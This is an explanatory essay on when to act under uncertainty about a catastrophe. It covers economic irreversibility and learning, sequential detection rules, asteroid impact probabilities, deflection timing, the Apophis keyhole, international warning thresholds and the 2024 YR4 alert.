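Economists disagree about whether irreversible investment or irreversible environmental damage matters more for climate policy. Charles Kolstad stressed the risk of wasted investment, since a country that builds pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small cannot quickly convert them to another use. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, also says the economic irreversibility is often larger, and he counts political inflexibility as part of it. Narain and Fisher (1999),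 in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, find the opposite using a model in which greenhouse gases accumulate and raise the chance of a catastrophe. But nobody in their model can act on new evidence, so it leaves out the main reason for delaying investment.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. In Pindyck's example, greater uncertainty about the cost of damage favours waiting. Saphores and Carr study uncertainty about the environment itself and conclude that a government should cut emissions immediately if that uncertainty is large enough. When to act therefore depends on what is uncertain and which mistake would be harder to undo, not just on whether the science is uncertain.

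### When the prospect of learning justifies more early action

If scientists expect to understand a threat much better in ten years, that can be a reason either to postpone precautions or to take more of them now.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) contains the simplest result. If the choice is all or nothing and one option is irreversible, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. A person who has committed cannot use the information, so it adds value only to staying uncommitted. In the two-period example, a better test lowers the cost of waiting and leaves the cost of acting now at 10.

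Expecting to learn more is a reason to delay an expensive response that can't be undone, but a reason to protect early when the harmful activity is what can't be undone. Epstein's example of the second case is a planner who can pave over farmland but can never turn a road back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave now.

Many decisions, however, are about how much to do, and the prospect of better information can then favor doing either more or less now. Epstein considers someone who must decide how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Better information will help that person invest well, which is a reason to save more. It also makes the person better off on average in the future, which is a reason to spend more today. The first effect is larger if the person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike of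 risk, is below 1, and the second is larger if it is above 1.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) apply similar reasoning to a product that may be toxic. People enjoy using it now, but any harm depends on their total exposure over two periods. The question is whether they should use less in the first period if they expect research to reveal the danger before the second.

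Research has two opposing effects on how much people use today. It will let them match their later use to the danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future more variable, because they will use a lot after good news and very little after bad news. This leads someone who likes to build up a reserve against an uncertain future to use less today.

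Prudence is the strength of that second motive. If *v*(*x*) is the satisfaction a person gets from consuming *x*, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues show that for small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of learning justifies more early precaution if and only if *P* is at least 2*A*.

The most common utility function in economics has constant relative risk aversion *γ*, so *A* is *γ*/*x* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*x*. The condition then reduces to *γ* ≤ 1. At exactly 1, learning makes no difference to today's choice. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, so the data do not show whether the condition holds.

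The simulations compare results with and without a rule that nobody can remove the product from the environment faster than it decays. They also vary the quality of the research, from revealing nothing to shifting the odds of serious harm from 50:50 to either 70:30 or 30:70. With *γ* at 0.5, as the research improves across this range, the best level of use today falls from 10 to 4 without the rule and to below 2 with it. With *γ* at 2, learning raises today's use without the rule, but with the rule, better research can lower or raise it, depending on how good the research already is.

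Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that this makes the case for flexibility look weaker than it is. They argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so people who don't meet it may still have reason to keep their options open. The dispute is partly about what "necessary" means. Gollier and colleagues wanted a condition that guarantees the result for every improvement in information, while Narain and colleagues point out that the result can hold in a particular case without such a condition.

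*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also argues that the effect holds widely, but finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings model, a single parameter, *γ*, measures both that reluctance and risk aversion. The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both find that the effect can fail when *γ* is high.

Epstein's simple result is more useful for an all-or-nothing response such as an evacuation. The conditions on prudence matter when a government decides how far to cut emissions or how much of a suspect product to allow.

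### Watching a stream of evidence

The two-period example has one test on one date. In practice, evidence often arrives bit by bit, and after each piece a government can respond, stand down or keep watching. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such decisions in the 1940s. His method sets two thresholds for the probability that the threat is real. The government responds if the probability rises above the upper threshold, stands down if it falls below the lower one, and keeps watching if it is in between.

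The two-period figures show where the lines come from. Suppose that one more test is available next week, using the detector from the previous section, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A week's delay means that the response will fail to prevent 5% of the loss. At probability *p*, responding now costs 10 and standing down costs 1,000*p*. Waiting for the test costs

*p* × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000) + (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 10.

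The 60 is the cost of a late response plus the 50 of damage that it fails to prevent. Waiting is the cheapest choice when *p* is between 0.06% and 6.2%. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others change one cost at a time:

| | Cost-loss ratio | Stand down below | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response costs 10, delay loses 5% | 1% | 0.06% | 6.2% |
| Response costs 10, delay loses 20% | 1% | 0.07% | 3.3% |
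| Response costs 50, delay loses 5% | 5% | 0.31% | 25% |

Under the cost-loss rule alone, the government would respond at 2%. But with another test due in a week and little lost by delay, it is better to wait. The probability above which the government should respond immediately falls if delay does more damage and rises if the response is more expensive. If more than one test is still to come, waiting is worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities.

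Wald assumed that a threat is either real or false from the start. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev analysed dangers that begin at an unknown time, such as a machine failure or an epidemic. He assumed that a false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, as does each day of delay after the danger begins. The best rule is then to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the danger has begun reaches a fixed threshold, which is higher when false alarms do more harm and lower when delay does more harm.

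To follow the probability, it is easiest to work with odds, meaning the probability that the danger has begun divided by the probability that it has not. If the danger has a chance *r* of beginning each day, the new odds are

(old odds + *r*)/(1 − *r*) × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the day's evidence appears when the danger has begun than when it has not. Say that *r* is 1%, and that an alarming reading appears on 60% of days once the danger has begun and on 20% of days before. An alarming reading then multiplies the odds by 3, and a quiet day multiplies them by a half. Starting from zero, three alarming days in a row take the probability to 2.9%, 10.9% and 28.6%. With the line at 20%, the alarm goes off on the third day. If the line were higher and the fourth day were quiet, the probability would drop back to 17.2%.

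A 20% threshold also limits false alarms to 80% of all alarms on average, because each alarm goes off only when the probability is at least 20%.

Pindyck solves a related problem in which the cost of pollution fluctuates and a government can adopt the policy at any time. If that cost fluctuates by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the policy's expected benefits are more than twice its cost. This is a high threshold, but it again applies to a policy that never stops working.

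All these rules depend on knowing how often each kind of evidence appears with and without the danger. At La Soufrière nobody knew those rates, and the most alarming evidence, a report of fresh glass in the ash, was mistaken. Given that report, a formula would have raised the probability just as the scientists did. Shiryaev also assumes that each day of delay does the same harm, which fits poorly with catastrophes in which the response works well until the deadline and then hardly works at all.

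### Will the evidence arrive before the deadline?

The arguments so far depend on evidence arriving in time to be useful. Epstein openly assumes that information arrives by itself as time passes. In Pindyck's two-period model, it arrives after ten years.

In the favourable case of the two-period example, a late response prevents 90% of the loss and the test is perfect. Suppose, however, that the result may not come before the decision deadline. If the deadline passes without anyone noticing, the government faces the full expected loss of 20. Waiting is then better than acting now only if the result has at least a 56% chance of arriving in time.

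Now suppose that the government, unlike the prefect of Guadeloupe, knows the deadline and will respond at the last moment if there is still no result. It can then expect a cost of at most 12, and waiting is worthwhile if the result has just a 20% chance of arriving in time. Knowing the deadline is therefore very valuable, even if the evidence comes no sooner.

Sometimes the first conclusive evidence is the catastrophe itself. In Narain and Fisher's model of climate change, people learn whether a catastrophe will happen only when it does, and by then they cannot adjust, so delay has no option value. A steep volcano that explodes at the start of its eruption comes close to this case, as does any threat whose early signs look the same whether or not it is real.

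In other cases waiting produces no evidence because somebody has to act to get it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers a decision-maker who can learn only by making an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. The usual argument for holding back may then no longer apply. Waiting until more is known is useful only if someone can say what will produce the knowledge. A release may still be unwise, since it could cause the harm in question.

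Even passive observation takes work. Without the seismographs that Tomblin recommended for Ruiz, the geologists would have learned little from months of waiting while the time for a response ran out.

Waiting is easiest to defend when better evidence arrives on a predictable schedule, as it often does for hurricanes and asteroids. However, a mission to deflect an asteroid may have to launch before the next useful observation.

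## Why an asteroid mission may have to launch before impact is certain

Astronomers can often tell decades ahead what day an asteroid might hit Earth, without knowing whether it will. A spacecraft takes years to build and fly, and the later it arrives, the harder it has to push the asteroid. The deadline for committing to a mission can therefore come while the probability of impact is still low.

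### How astronomers calculate an impact probability

A small error in an asteroid's estimated orbital period produces a larger error in its predicted position with every trip round the Sun. By the day of a possible impact, the positions that fit astronomers' observations are spread over a long, thin region along the asteroid's path. The impact probability is roughly the share of this region that Earth covers.

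Computers can estimate the probability of impact by simulating thousands of possible orbits and counting those that hit Earth. *NEOviz* (2024), which describes a program for displaying asteroid orbits, does this for Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres across, using the observations available on 27 December 2004. Of 10,000 simulated orbits, 115 hit Earth in April 2029, a probability of 1.15%. *Use of the Semilinear Method to predict the Impact Corridor on Ground* (2020) reports that the monitoring systems' figure that day was 2.7%. Chance would shift a count of 115 by only about ten either way, so the gap probably comes from how the programs fitted the observations.

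The probability often rises before it falls. Imagine 800 asteroids, each with a region 1,280,000 km long that has Earth somewhere inside it. Earth is about 12,800 km wide, so if every position in the region is equally likely, each asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting. New observations then halve every region, and Earth stays inside half of them:

| Length of region | Asteroids that could still hit | Probability for each | Asteroids ruled out |
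|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 km | 800 | 1% | 0 |
| 640,000 km | 400 | 2% | 400 |
| 320,000 km | 200 | 4% | 600 |
| 160,000 km | 100 | 8% | 700 |

The expected number of impacts is eight in every row. An asteroid whose impact probability has climbed from 1% to 4% is as likely to drop to zero next as to rise to 8%, even though the climb makes it look more dangerous. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes this rise and fall as typical. Real regions are densest in the middle, so the fall is less abrupt than in the table, but it can still be quick. The probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 fell from 2.8% to 0.001% in a week, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

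Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 3% probability happen 3% of the time. If 100 asteroids each have a well-calibrated 3% chance of impact, 97 will pass Earth safely, as Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency (ESA) pointed out in a CBS News report. Those 97 are not forecasting errors, and the forecasts would be badly wrong if half of the 100 hit Earth. A space agency that launched a mission at every 3% warning would have 97 false alarms for every three asteroids that would have hit Earth. The cost-loss rule still supports launching if a mission costs less than 3% of the loss it would prevent.

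### Why a later push has to be harder

The most effective way to deflect an asteroid is to push it forwards or backwards along its orbit. A sideways push only makes it swing slightly from side to side of its old path, while a forward push changes how long each orbit takes. Koenig and Chyba (2007), in *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles*, derive the effect. On a nearly circular orbit, raising the asteroid's speed by one part in a million makes the orbit two parts in a million larger and its period three parts in a million longer. The asteroid then falls further behind schedule on every orbit, so that

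displacement ≈ 3 × velocity change × time left.

To make the asteroid miss, Koenig and Chyba assume that it has to be one Earth radius, about 6,370 km, from where it would otherwise have been. The formula gives the following velocity changes:

| Time left before impact | Velocity change needed |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.34 cm/s |
| 10 years | 0.67 cm/s |
| 5 years | 1.3 cm/s |
| 2 years | 3.4 cm/s |
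| 1 year | 6.7 cm/s |

These figures are rough. Earth's gravity pulls passing asteroids inwards, which makes the planet effectively about 1.4 times as wide a target at typical speeds, although most asteroids' approach angle offsets some of this. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reports that some asteroids need a push ten times larger or smaller than others with the same time left. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) allows 15,000 km of displacement for safety, which by the same formula requires a push of about 1.6 cm/s ten years before the predicted impact.

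The simplest way to push the asteroid is to crash a spacecraft into it. The National Research Council estimates that five tons of spacecraft arriving at 10 km/s would change the speed of a rocky asteroid 240 metres across by 1 cm/s. One such spacecraft could move the asteroid by an Earth radius with ten years left, but it would take seven spacecraft with one year left. The estimate depends heavily on how much rock the crash throws off, because the recoil adds to the push. A porous asteroid may throw off very little.

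Koenig and Chyba simulated crashing spacecraft into asteroids, using the real orbits of 795 asteroids. If every asteroid were 500 metres across, one launch would be enough for 93% of them, provided the spacecraft hit 20 years before the predicted impact. But the launch also has to wait until Earth and the asteroid are in suitable positions. In the simulations, the chance of an opportunity at least as good as the one assumed was 60% within ten years and 80% within 20. They expect more elaborate routes to shorten the wait.

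Building and flight time move the deadline earlier still. The National Research Council says that designing, building and launching a mission typically takes more than five years. Suppose this takes six years, the flight takes two, and the spacecraft can change the asteroid's speed by 2 cm/s. The push has to come at least 3.4 years before impact, so the government must commit to the mission at least 11.4 years before impact. If it waited for an observation due eight years before impact, the spacecraft would not reach the asteroid until the day of impact. A rushed programme could shorten the six years at great expense, and building the spacecraft in advance would eliminate most of that time.

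The next chance to observe an asteroid may come after the deadline for launching a mission, because many asteroids are visible only when they are near Earth and well away from the Sun in the sky. *Threat Characterization*, a 2006 white paper by Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues, notes that Apophis was about to go more than six years without new optical tracking. It warns that a mission may have to launch at a fairly low impact probability because the next observation would come too late.

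### Apophis and the 600-metre keyhole

The December 2004 alert over Apophis lasted only a few days. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall that astronomers found the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out the main threat for 2029. A small chance remained that the 2029 flyby would put Apophis on course to hit Earth in 2036.

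During the flyby, Earth's gravity will change Apophis's orbit by an amount that depends on how close the asteroid comes. At one distance, the new orbit would take about seven-sixths of a year. Seven years later, after six orbits, Apophis would reach the same place as Earth at the same time. A keyhole is the narrow range of flyby distances that leads to a later impact.

The 2036 keyhole was only about 600 metres wide, because the flyby greatly magnifies small differences in position. Schweickart and colleagues put the keyhole at 5.73 Earth radii from the centre of the planet, while their best estimate of the asteroid's path was 5.94. Earth's effective width for Apophis, allowing for gravity, is 27,600 km, so each metre of difference in 2029 would become about 46 km by 2036 (27,600 km divided by 600 metres).

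This magnification would have made an early deflection very easy. The group's white paper on the gravity tractor, *Threat Mitigation*, estimates that a push in about 2027 would need to change the asteroid's speed by only two millionths of a metre per second, or about 7 millimetres an hour. By the formula above, that would shift Apophis roughly 380 metres in two years, enough to move it from the middle of the keyhole to outside it. After the flyby, the asteroid would have to be pushed clear of the whole Earth, which would take a change of about 5 cm/s, some 25,000 times as large.

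A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and uses its own slight gravity to pull it. Schweickart and colleagues calculate that a one-tonne tractor could have moved Apophis out of the keyhole in 20 days. At the same rate of pull, the deflection needed after 2029 would take more than 1,300 years.

The difficulty was finding out whether Apophis was heading for the keyhole at all. In a companion paper, also in *Threat Mitigation*, on a spacecraft that would dock with an asteroid and push it, Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues assumed that a deflection mission would have to launch in 2021. They expected that by then 17 years of optical tracking and several rounds of radar would have reduced the region of possible positions in 2029 to about 30 km. Even if Apophis was on course to hit Earth, the calculated probability of impact would have been 1 in 125 or less.

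The figure follows from a bell-shaped region with a standard deviation of 30 km. The highest probability that such a region can give is about

0.4 × width of the target ÷ standard deviation,

which here is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30, or 0.8%. That is the result when the best estimate lies exactly on the keyhole. If the estimate was off by two standard deviations, which is unlucky but not extraordinary, an asteroid on course to hit would have shown a probability of only about 1 in 900.

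A government with a trigger of 1% would therefore never have launched, even if Apophis was going to hit. The trigger had to be below 0.8% to be of any use, and at that level about 124 of every 125 missions would be false alarms. The missions may still be worth the money. Schweickart and colleagues compare the Apophis mission with Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that cost less than $150 million in the 1990s. At $150 million a launch and odds of 1 in 125, preventing one impact would cost about $19 billion. The National Research Council compares impacts by asteroids from 100 to many hundreds of metres across with the worst earthquakes in history and the Second World War, so the loss would probably be far larger than $19 billion.

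Apophis may be unusual, because the National Research Council thinks fewer than 10% of near-Earth objects have paths that can pass through keyholes. For an asteroid heading straight for Earth, the target is thousands of kilometres wide, so the probability at the deadline could be much higher. But if the standard deviation were still ten times Earth's effective width, the same formula would give at most 4%.

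### The proposed transponder

Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, wanted to improve the tracking by putting a radio transponder on or near Apophis. A transponder answers signals from Earth, which lets trackers measure its distance precisely. In June 2005 the B612 Foundation, an asteroid-defence group he had helped found, asked NASA to investigate whether the mission was needed soon. NASA concluded that both the transponder and any deflection mission could wait until after radar observations in 2013, the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams reported at the time.

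The 2006 white papers include a similar plan from Steve Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), who recommended sending a transponder if the 2013 observations still left a chance of impact. Schweickart and colleagues add that the same spacecraft could also deflect Apophis. It would fly alongside the asteroid while astronomers tracked it, and would start pushing only if Apophis was heading for the keyhole. Otherwise, the spacecraft could study the asteroid without moving it, even though the mission would have been launched on a false alarm.

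Better tracking would also reduce the push required. Schweickart and colleagues advise moving an asteroid by at least half the width of the remaining region plus half the width of the target. For a 30 km region and a 600-metre keyhole, that is just over 15 km. If the transponder had already shown that Apophis was in the keyhole, 300 metres would be enough. A spacecraft that crashes into the asteroid cannot do this tracking first, so a second spacecraft would have to go ahead of it.

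Astronomers eventually ruled out the threat from Apophis using observations from the ground. Giorgini (2008) put the chance of an impact in 2036 at 1 in 45,000. By 2013 it was about one in a billion, according to *APOPHIS* (2021), a study of the coming flyby. *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis* (2013) found twenty keyholes for later impacts, including one in 2068 with a probability of about two in a million. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the Yarkovsky effect, a tiny push on an asteroid as it gives off heat absorbed from the Sun. In March 2021 new radar measurements reduced the uncertainty in the 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few. JPL's *NASA Analysis* (2021) reports that these measurements ruled out any impact for at least a century.

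NASA's decision to wait looks sound even without hindsight. The 2013 observations were due eight years before the assumed launch date, so NASA lost little by waiting for them and could still decide on a mission afterward. But the evidence depended on working radar, and Schweickart and colleagues had warned that funding for the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico was unreliable. Arecibo collapsed in December 2020, and the observations that finally ruled out an impact by Apophis came from antennas in California and West Virginia.

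### Moving the risk between countries

Astronomers can often identify the strip of Earth's surface where an asteroid could hit long before they know whether it will. They know the plane of its orbit within months, but its position along the orbit stays uncertain for years. The possible impact points therefore form a line that is often no more than a few tens of kilometres wide but can stretch across the whole face of the planet. Schweickart and colleagues call this line the path of risk. It usually crosses many national borders, and governments may not learn which country the asteroid would hit until a deflection is already under way.

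A push along the orbit moves the impact point along the same path across Earth. If the asteroid speeds up, its orbit gets longer and it arrives later, so it hits closer to the trailing edge of the moving Earth. If it slows down, the impact point moves the other way. A strong enough push moves the point off the planet, but a weaker one only moves it elsewhere on the path. Ignoring gravity and Earth's rotation, a push half as strong as needed would move an impact from the centre of Earth's disc by about 3,300 km, the distance from Lisbon to Kyiv.

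Suppose an asteroid is certain to hit country A. A deflection mission has a 90% chance of success, a 5% chance of doing nothing and a 5% chance of moving the impact point to country B. The mission cuts the overall chance of an impact from 100% to 10%, but raises country B's risk from zero to 5%. Pushing the asteroid the other way would put a different country at risk instead, so whoever controls the spacecraft chooses which country faces that risk. Schweickart and colleagues point out that the agency responsible could face enormous claims for damages unless other governments agreed in advance to cover them.

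A deflection could even make a harmless asteroid dangerous. Apophis's region of possible positions once contained several keyholes, so a poorly controlled push might have moved the asteroid into one of them, or only postponed an impact by a few years. Schweickart and colleagues use this risk to argue for slow methods, which let controllers track the asteroid and adjust the push as they go. They advocated two such methods, the tugboat and the gravity tractor, so they had a stake in that conclusion. The National Research Council cautions that slow methods usually need decades of warning.

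Agreement may be easier early, while every country on the path still has some chance of being hit and could gain from a deflection. Once the impact point is known, countries elsewhere on the path can only lose from one. But the National Research Council expects that long warnings may lead to political indecision, because they usually come with great uncertainty about whether the asteroid will hit. When Schweickart and colleagues wrote in 2006, nobody had developed criteria for deciding when to deflect an asteroid.

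## Agreed impact probabilities for asteroid warning and mission planning

In 2006, Schweickart and colleagues wrote that nobody had developed criteria for deflecting an asteroid. No international body was then responsible for developing them. Since 2013, two bodies set up on the recommendation of a United Nations committee have shared part of that responsibility, though neither can order a launch. NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), whose members track asteroids and calculate their paths. The European Space Agency chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which national space agencies work out what missions could do about a dangerous asteroid.

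### The 2017 criteria

SMPAG accepted three criteria at a meeting in Vienna in February 2017. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives them as follows:

| Action | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Preparation on the ground begins | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
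| SMPAG starts planning missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

The 1% figure for warnings is a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late for people to act. SMPAG adds that the public and governments can understand 1%, and that an alert shows that IAWN is working, though this last reason is unrelated to the danger from the asteroid. The size limit is low because the blast or fragments from most objects over 10 metres could reach the ground. For ground preparation, SMPAG chose 20 metres after an asteroid of about 18 metres exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, injuring more than 1,500 people.

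Mission planning has to start at a lower impact probability than ground preparation because a space mission takes years, while an evacuation takes days or weeks. SMPAG instead justifies the higher probability for ground preparation by saying that planners need to know the strip of Earth's surface at risk. That reason is weaker because, at 10%, the asteroid's possible positions still stretch over roughly ten times the width of Earth, so the strip still runs right across the planet.

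Astronomers rarely know an asteroid's size when they discover it, so the criteria also allow them to use its brightness. The standard conversion is

diameter in km = 1,329 × 10^(−*H*/5) ÷ √albedo,

where *H* is the absolute magnitude, which is lower for brighter objects, and albedo is the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. SMPAG's limit for mission planning is an *H* of 26. That corresponds to 48 metres for a very dark asteroid with an albedo of 3%, but only 22 metres for one with an albedo of 15%. SMPAG chose the dark case deliberately, and accepted that it would sometimes start planning for an asteroid smaller than 50 metres.

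### The 2021 US benchmarks

SMPAG's criteria cover planning but not the decision to launch. A US government working group proposed benchmarks for that decision in the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021). The report recommends that the United States consider a reconnaissance mission whenever an asteroid meets SMPAG's mission-planning criterion and there is enough time, which probably means more than three years. The threshold is low because such a mission resembles those that space agencies already fly for science and would be useful even if the asteroid proved harmless.

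For a mission to deflect or destroy an asteroid, the working group set stricter conditions:

- The probability of impact is above 10%, and the impact would come within 50 years.
- A mission is technically feasible and much more likely to reduce the chance of impact than to increase it.
- Waiting for a better prediction would substantially reduce the chance of success.
- An impact would probably kill about 100 or more people in the United States whom an evacuation could not save, or cost the country more than the mission.

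Meeting these conditions leads only to a recommendation to consider a mission, whereas the Red Cross funds for acting on forecasts release money automatically once their conditions are met. The working group did not address political and legal questions. It also set no benchmark for asteroids that threaten only other countries, and advises consulting international partners in those cases.

### Comparing the thresholds with costs and losses

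The National Science and Technology Council puts the cost of a prevention mission at roughly $400 million to $800 million. It also cites a 2019 NASA study that priced a small spacecraft to survey Apophis at about $69 million. Under the cost-loss rule, dividing the cost of a mission by the probability of impact gives the loss that the mission must prevent to break even:

| Cost of mission | Probability 1% | Probability 3% | Probability 10% |
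|---|---|---|---|
| $69 million | $6.9 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $400 million | $40 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion |
| $800 million | $80 billion | $27 billion | $8 billion |

These figures assume that the mission always works. If it works half the time, they double.

The 10% benchmark is right only when a mission costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The council compares asteroid damage with the California wildfires of 2018, which cost about $28 billion. An $800 million mission to prevent a loss of that size is worth launching once the probability of impact reaches about 3%. If the impact would cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 80%.

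The economic condition does not correct for this, because it compares the mission's cost with the full damage from an impact and ignores the chance that the asteroid will miss. An asteroid with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage meets the condition, since $1 billion is more than $800 million, but the expected loss is only $100 million. For very destructive asteroids, the benchmark is too strict, because it rules out missions that would be good value at an impact probability of 2% or 3%.

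The prospect of better evidence can justify a high trigger, as in the earlier examples of waiting for a test. But the working group already requires that waiting would substantially reduce the chance of success, and in that case a 10% minimum may block a mission until it is too late. The proposed Apophis mission would have failed both US benchmarks because the impact probability at launch was at most 0.8%. A high minimum may still help protect against other risks, such as accidentally moving the impact point to another country.

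The 1% trigger for reconnaissance is easier to defend. Suppose a government spends $69 million on surveying the asteroid first, and pays for an $800 million prevention mission only if the threat is real. At a 1% impact probability, its expected cost is $77 million ($69 million plus 1% of $800 million), so it breaks even if it would prevent a loss of $7.7 billion. If it launched the prevention mission straight away, the break-even loss would be $80 billion. Surveying first works only if there is time for both missions. Planning costs even less, and at 1% a $1 million study would break even if it helped to prevent $100 million of damage.

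Agreeing on a threshold doesn't settle who will pay. In April 2024 NASA and FEMA, the US emergency management agency, held a tabletop exercise about an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting Earth in about 14 years. The asteroid was about to pass behind the Sun, which would delay further observations by at least seven months. According to NASA's report on the exercise, many participants wanted more information as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would fund a mission to collect it until the risk was more definite. At a 72% chance of impact, an $800 million mission would break even if it prevented a loss of $1.1 billion, so the participants' doubts had little to do with whether the threshold should be 1% or 10%.

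### The alert over 2024 YR4

The first real test of the criteria began on 27 December 2024, when a survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. It had passed Earth two days earlier at about twice the distance of the Moon. It orbits the Sun every four years, so it would return in 2028 and 2032. Early calculations put its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the response from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. The Goldstone radar in California could have measured the asteroid's position very precisely, but only until about 29 December, when its risk was just starting to attract attention. The Arecibo telescope, which is no longer standing, could have reached the asteroid with its radar for longer. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, thinks Arecibo would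 probably have ended the alert early.

JPL, ESA and the Italian service NEODyS calculated the probability independently. In late January their estimates were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89% respectively, so the date the asteroid crossed the 1% threshold depended partly on whose estimate was used. The three centres checked one another's data but kept their own methods, and IAWN prepared its notification only after all three estimates had passed 1% on 27 January. IAWN issued the warning two days later, its first outside an exercise, and the United Nations passed it on to its member states.

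| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting Earth | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its warning |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG decides that it is too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG calls it premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% (JPL) | None; the probability peaks |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The warning criterion worked as a trigger, but the mission-planning criterion was more like a prompt for discussion. The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, so it may not have exceeded 50 metres, but its absolute magnitude of about 24 was well within the brightness limit. SMPAG acknowledged that its threshold for becoming active was a 1% impact probability and a size of 50 metres, but postponed its decision until about the end of April, or sooner if the threat grew. Borzych explains that the thresholds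 were guidance rather than orders. Both NASA and SMPAG reasoned that astronomers would have nearly all the data they could get by late April, and that waiting would lose little time. Meanwhile, some NASA engineers began informally studying possible missions.

Waiting three months was worthwhile because almost eight years remained and the observations would probably settle the question. ESA and NASA made a similar judgement about Lucy, a spacecraft on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit. Pictures from Lucy might have made the predicted orbit ten times more precise, but taking them would have been risky and expensive. Telescopes on the ground could achieve the same improvement within about a month, so ESA made no formal request for the pictures.

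The decision would have been much harder if the observations had ended without a clear answer. At its February meeting, IAWN (2025) agreed to issue another notification if the impact probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April, after which telescopes on the ground would not see it again until June 2028. Davide Farnocchia of JPL told the meeting that the probability was likely to fall below 0.1%, but that there was a real chance that a significant risk would remain. If it had, governments would have had to decide whether to start building spacecraft at a probability of a few per cent or lose three years of preparation time.

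Moonlight prevented new observations between 9 and 15 February. After they resumed, the probability peaked at 3.1% according to JPL, 2.8% according to ESA and 2.3% according to NEODyS. These values met the US benchmark for reconnaissance but not the one for prevention. New measurements soon narrowed the range of possible positions until Earth fell outside it. The probability was below 1% by 20 February, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) followed four days later. SMPAG had not recommended a mission.

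Neither body appears to have changed the thresholds afterwards. SMPAG's October *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists the criteria as completed and applied, and mentions no plan to revise them. The changes Borzych describes concern communication. Astronomers who study asteroids' size and composition had learned of 2024 YR4 too late to use some telescopes, so IAWN's administrators tried out automatic alerts in April 2025.

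The thresholds may be reached more often as searches improve. In a presentation to IAWN, Farnocchia estimated that an asteroid of this size would reach a 1% impact probability about once in 50 years. Two new observatories, NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys do, and Borzych expects more frequent alerts as a result.

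### Missions to protect the Moon

As the risk to Earth disappeared, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to about 4%. Debris from such an impact could increase the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit up to a thousandfold for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites. SMPAG had written its criteria for impacts on Earth, and both notifications listed on IAWN's *2024 YR4* page concern Earth.

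The 4% agrees with the formula used earlier for Apophis. The Moon was a target about 2,630 km wide, measured along the asteroid's range of possible positions, and the standard deviation of those positions was 23,000 km. The highest possible probability was therefore 0.4 × 2,630 ÷ 23,000, or 4.6%. The best estimate of the asteroid's position was a little under half a standard deviation from the target, which reduces the probability to 4.2%.

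In August 2025 the next observations from the ground were almost three years away. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, worked out what a government could do if the lunar impact were confirmed:

| Option | Launch or change of course |
|---|---|
| Divert Psyche, a NASA spacecraft on its way to another asteroid | June–July 2026 |
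| Divert OSIRIS-APEX, a NASA spacecraft on its way to Apophis | September 2026–June 2027 |
| Launch Janus, a pair of small spacecraft in storage | June or December 2028 |
| Launch a new reconnaissance spacecraft | Best in late 2028 |
| Deflect the asteroid with a collision | June–July 2028 |
| Break it up with a nuclear explosive | Late 2029–late 2031 |
| Break it up with a collision | April 2030–April 2032 |

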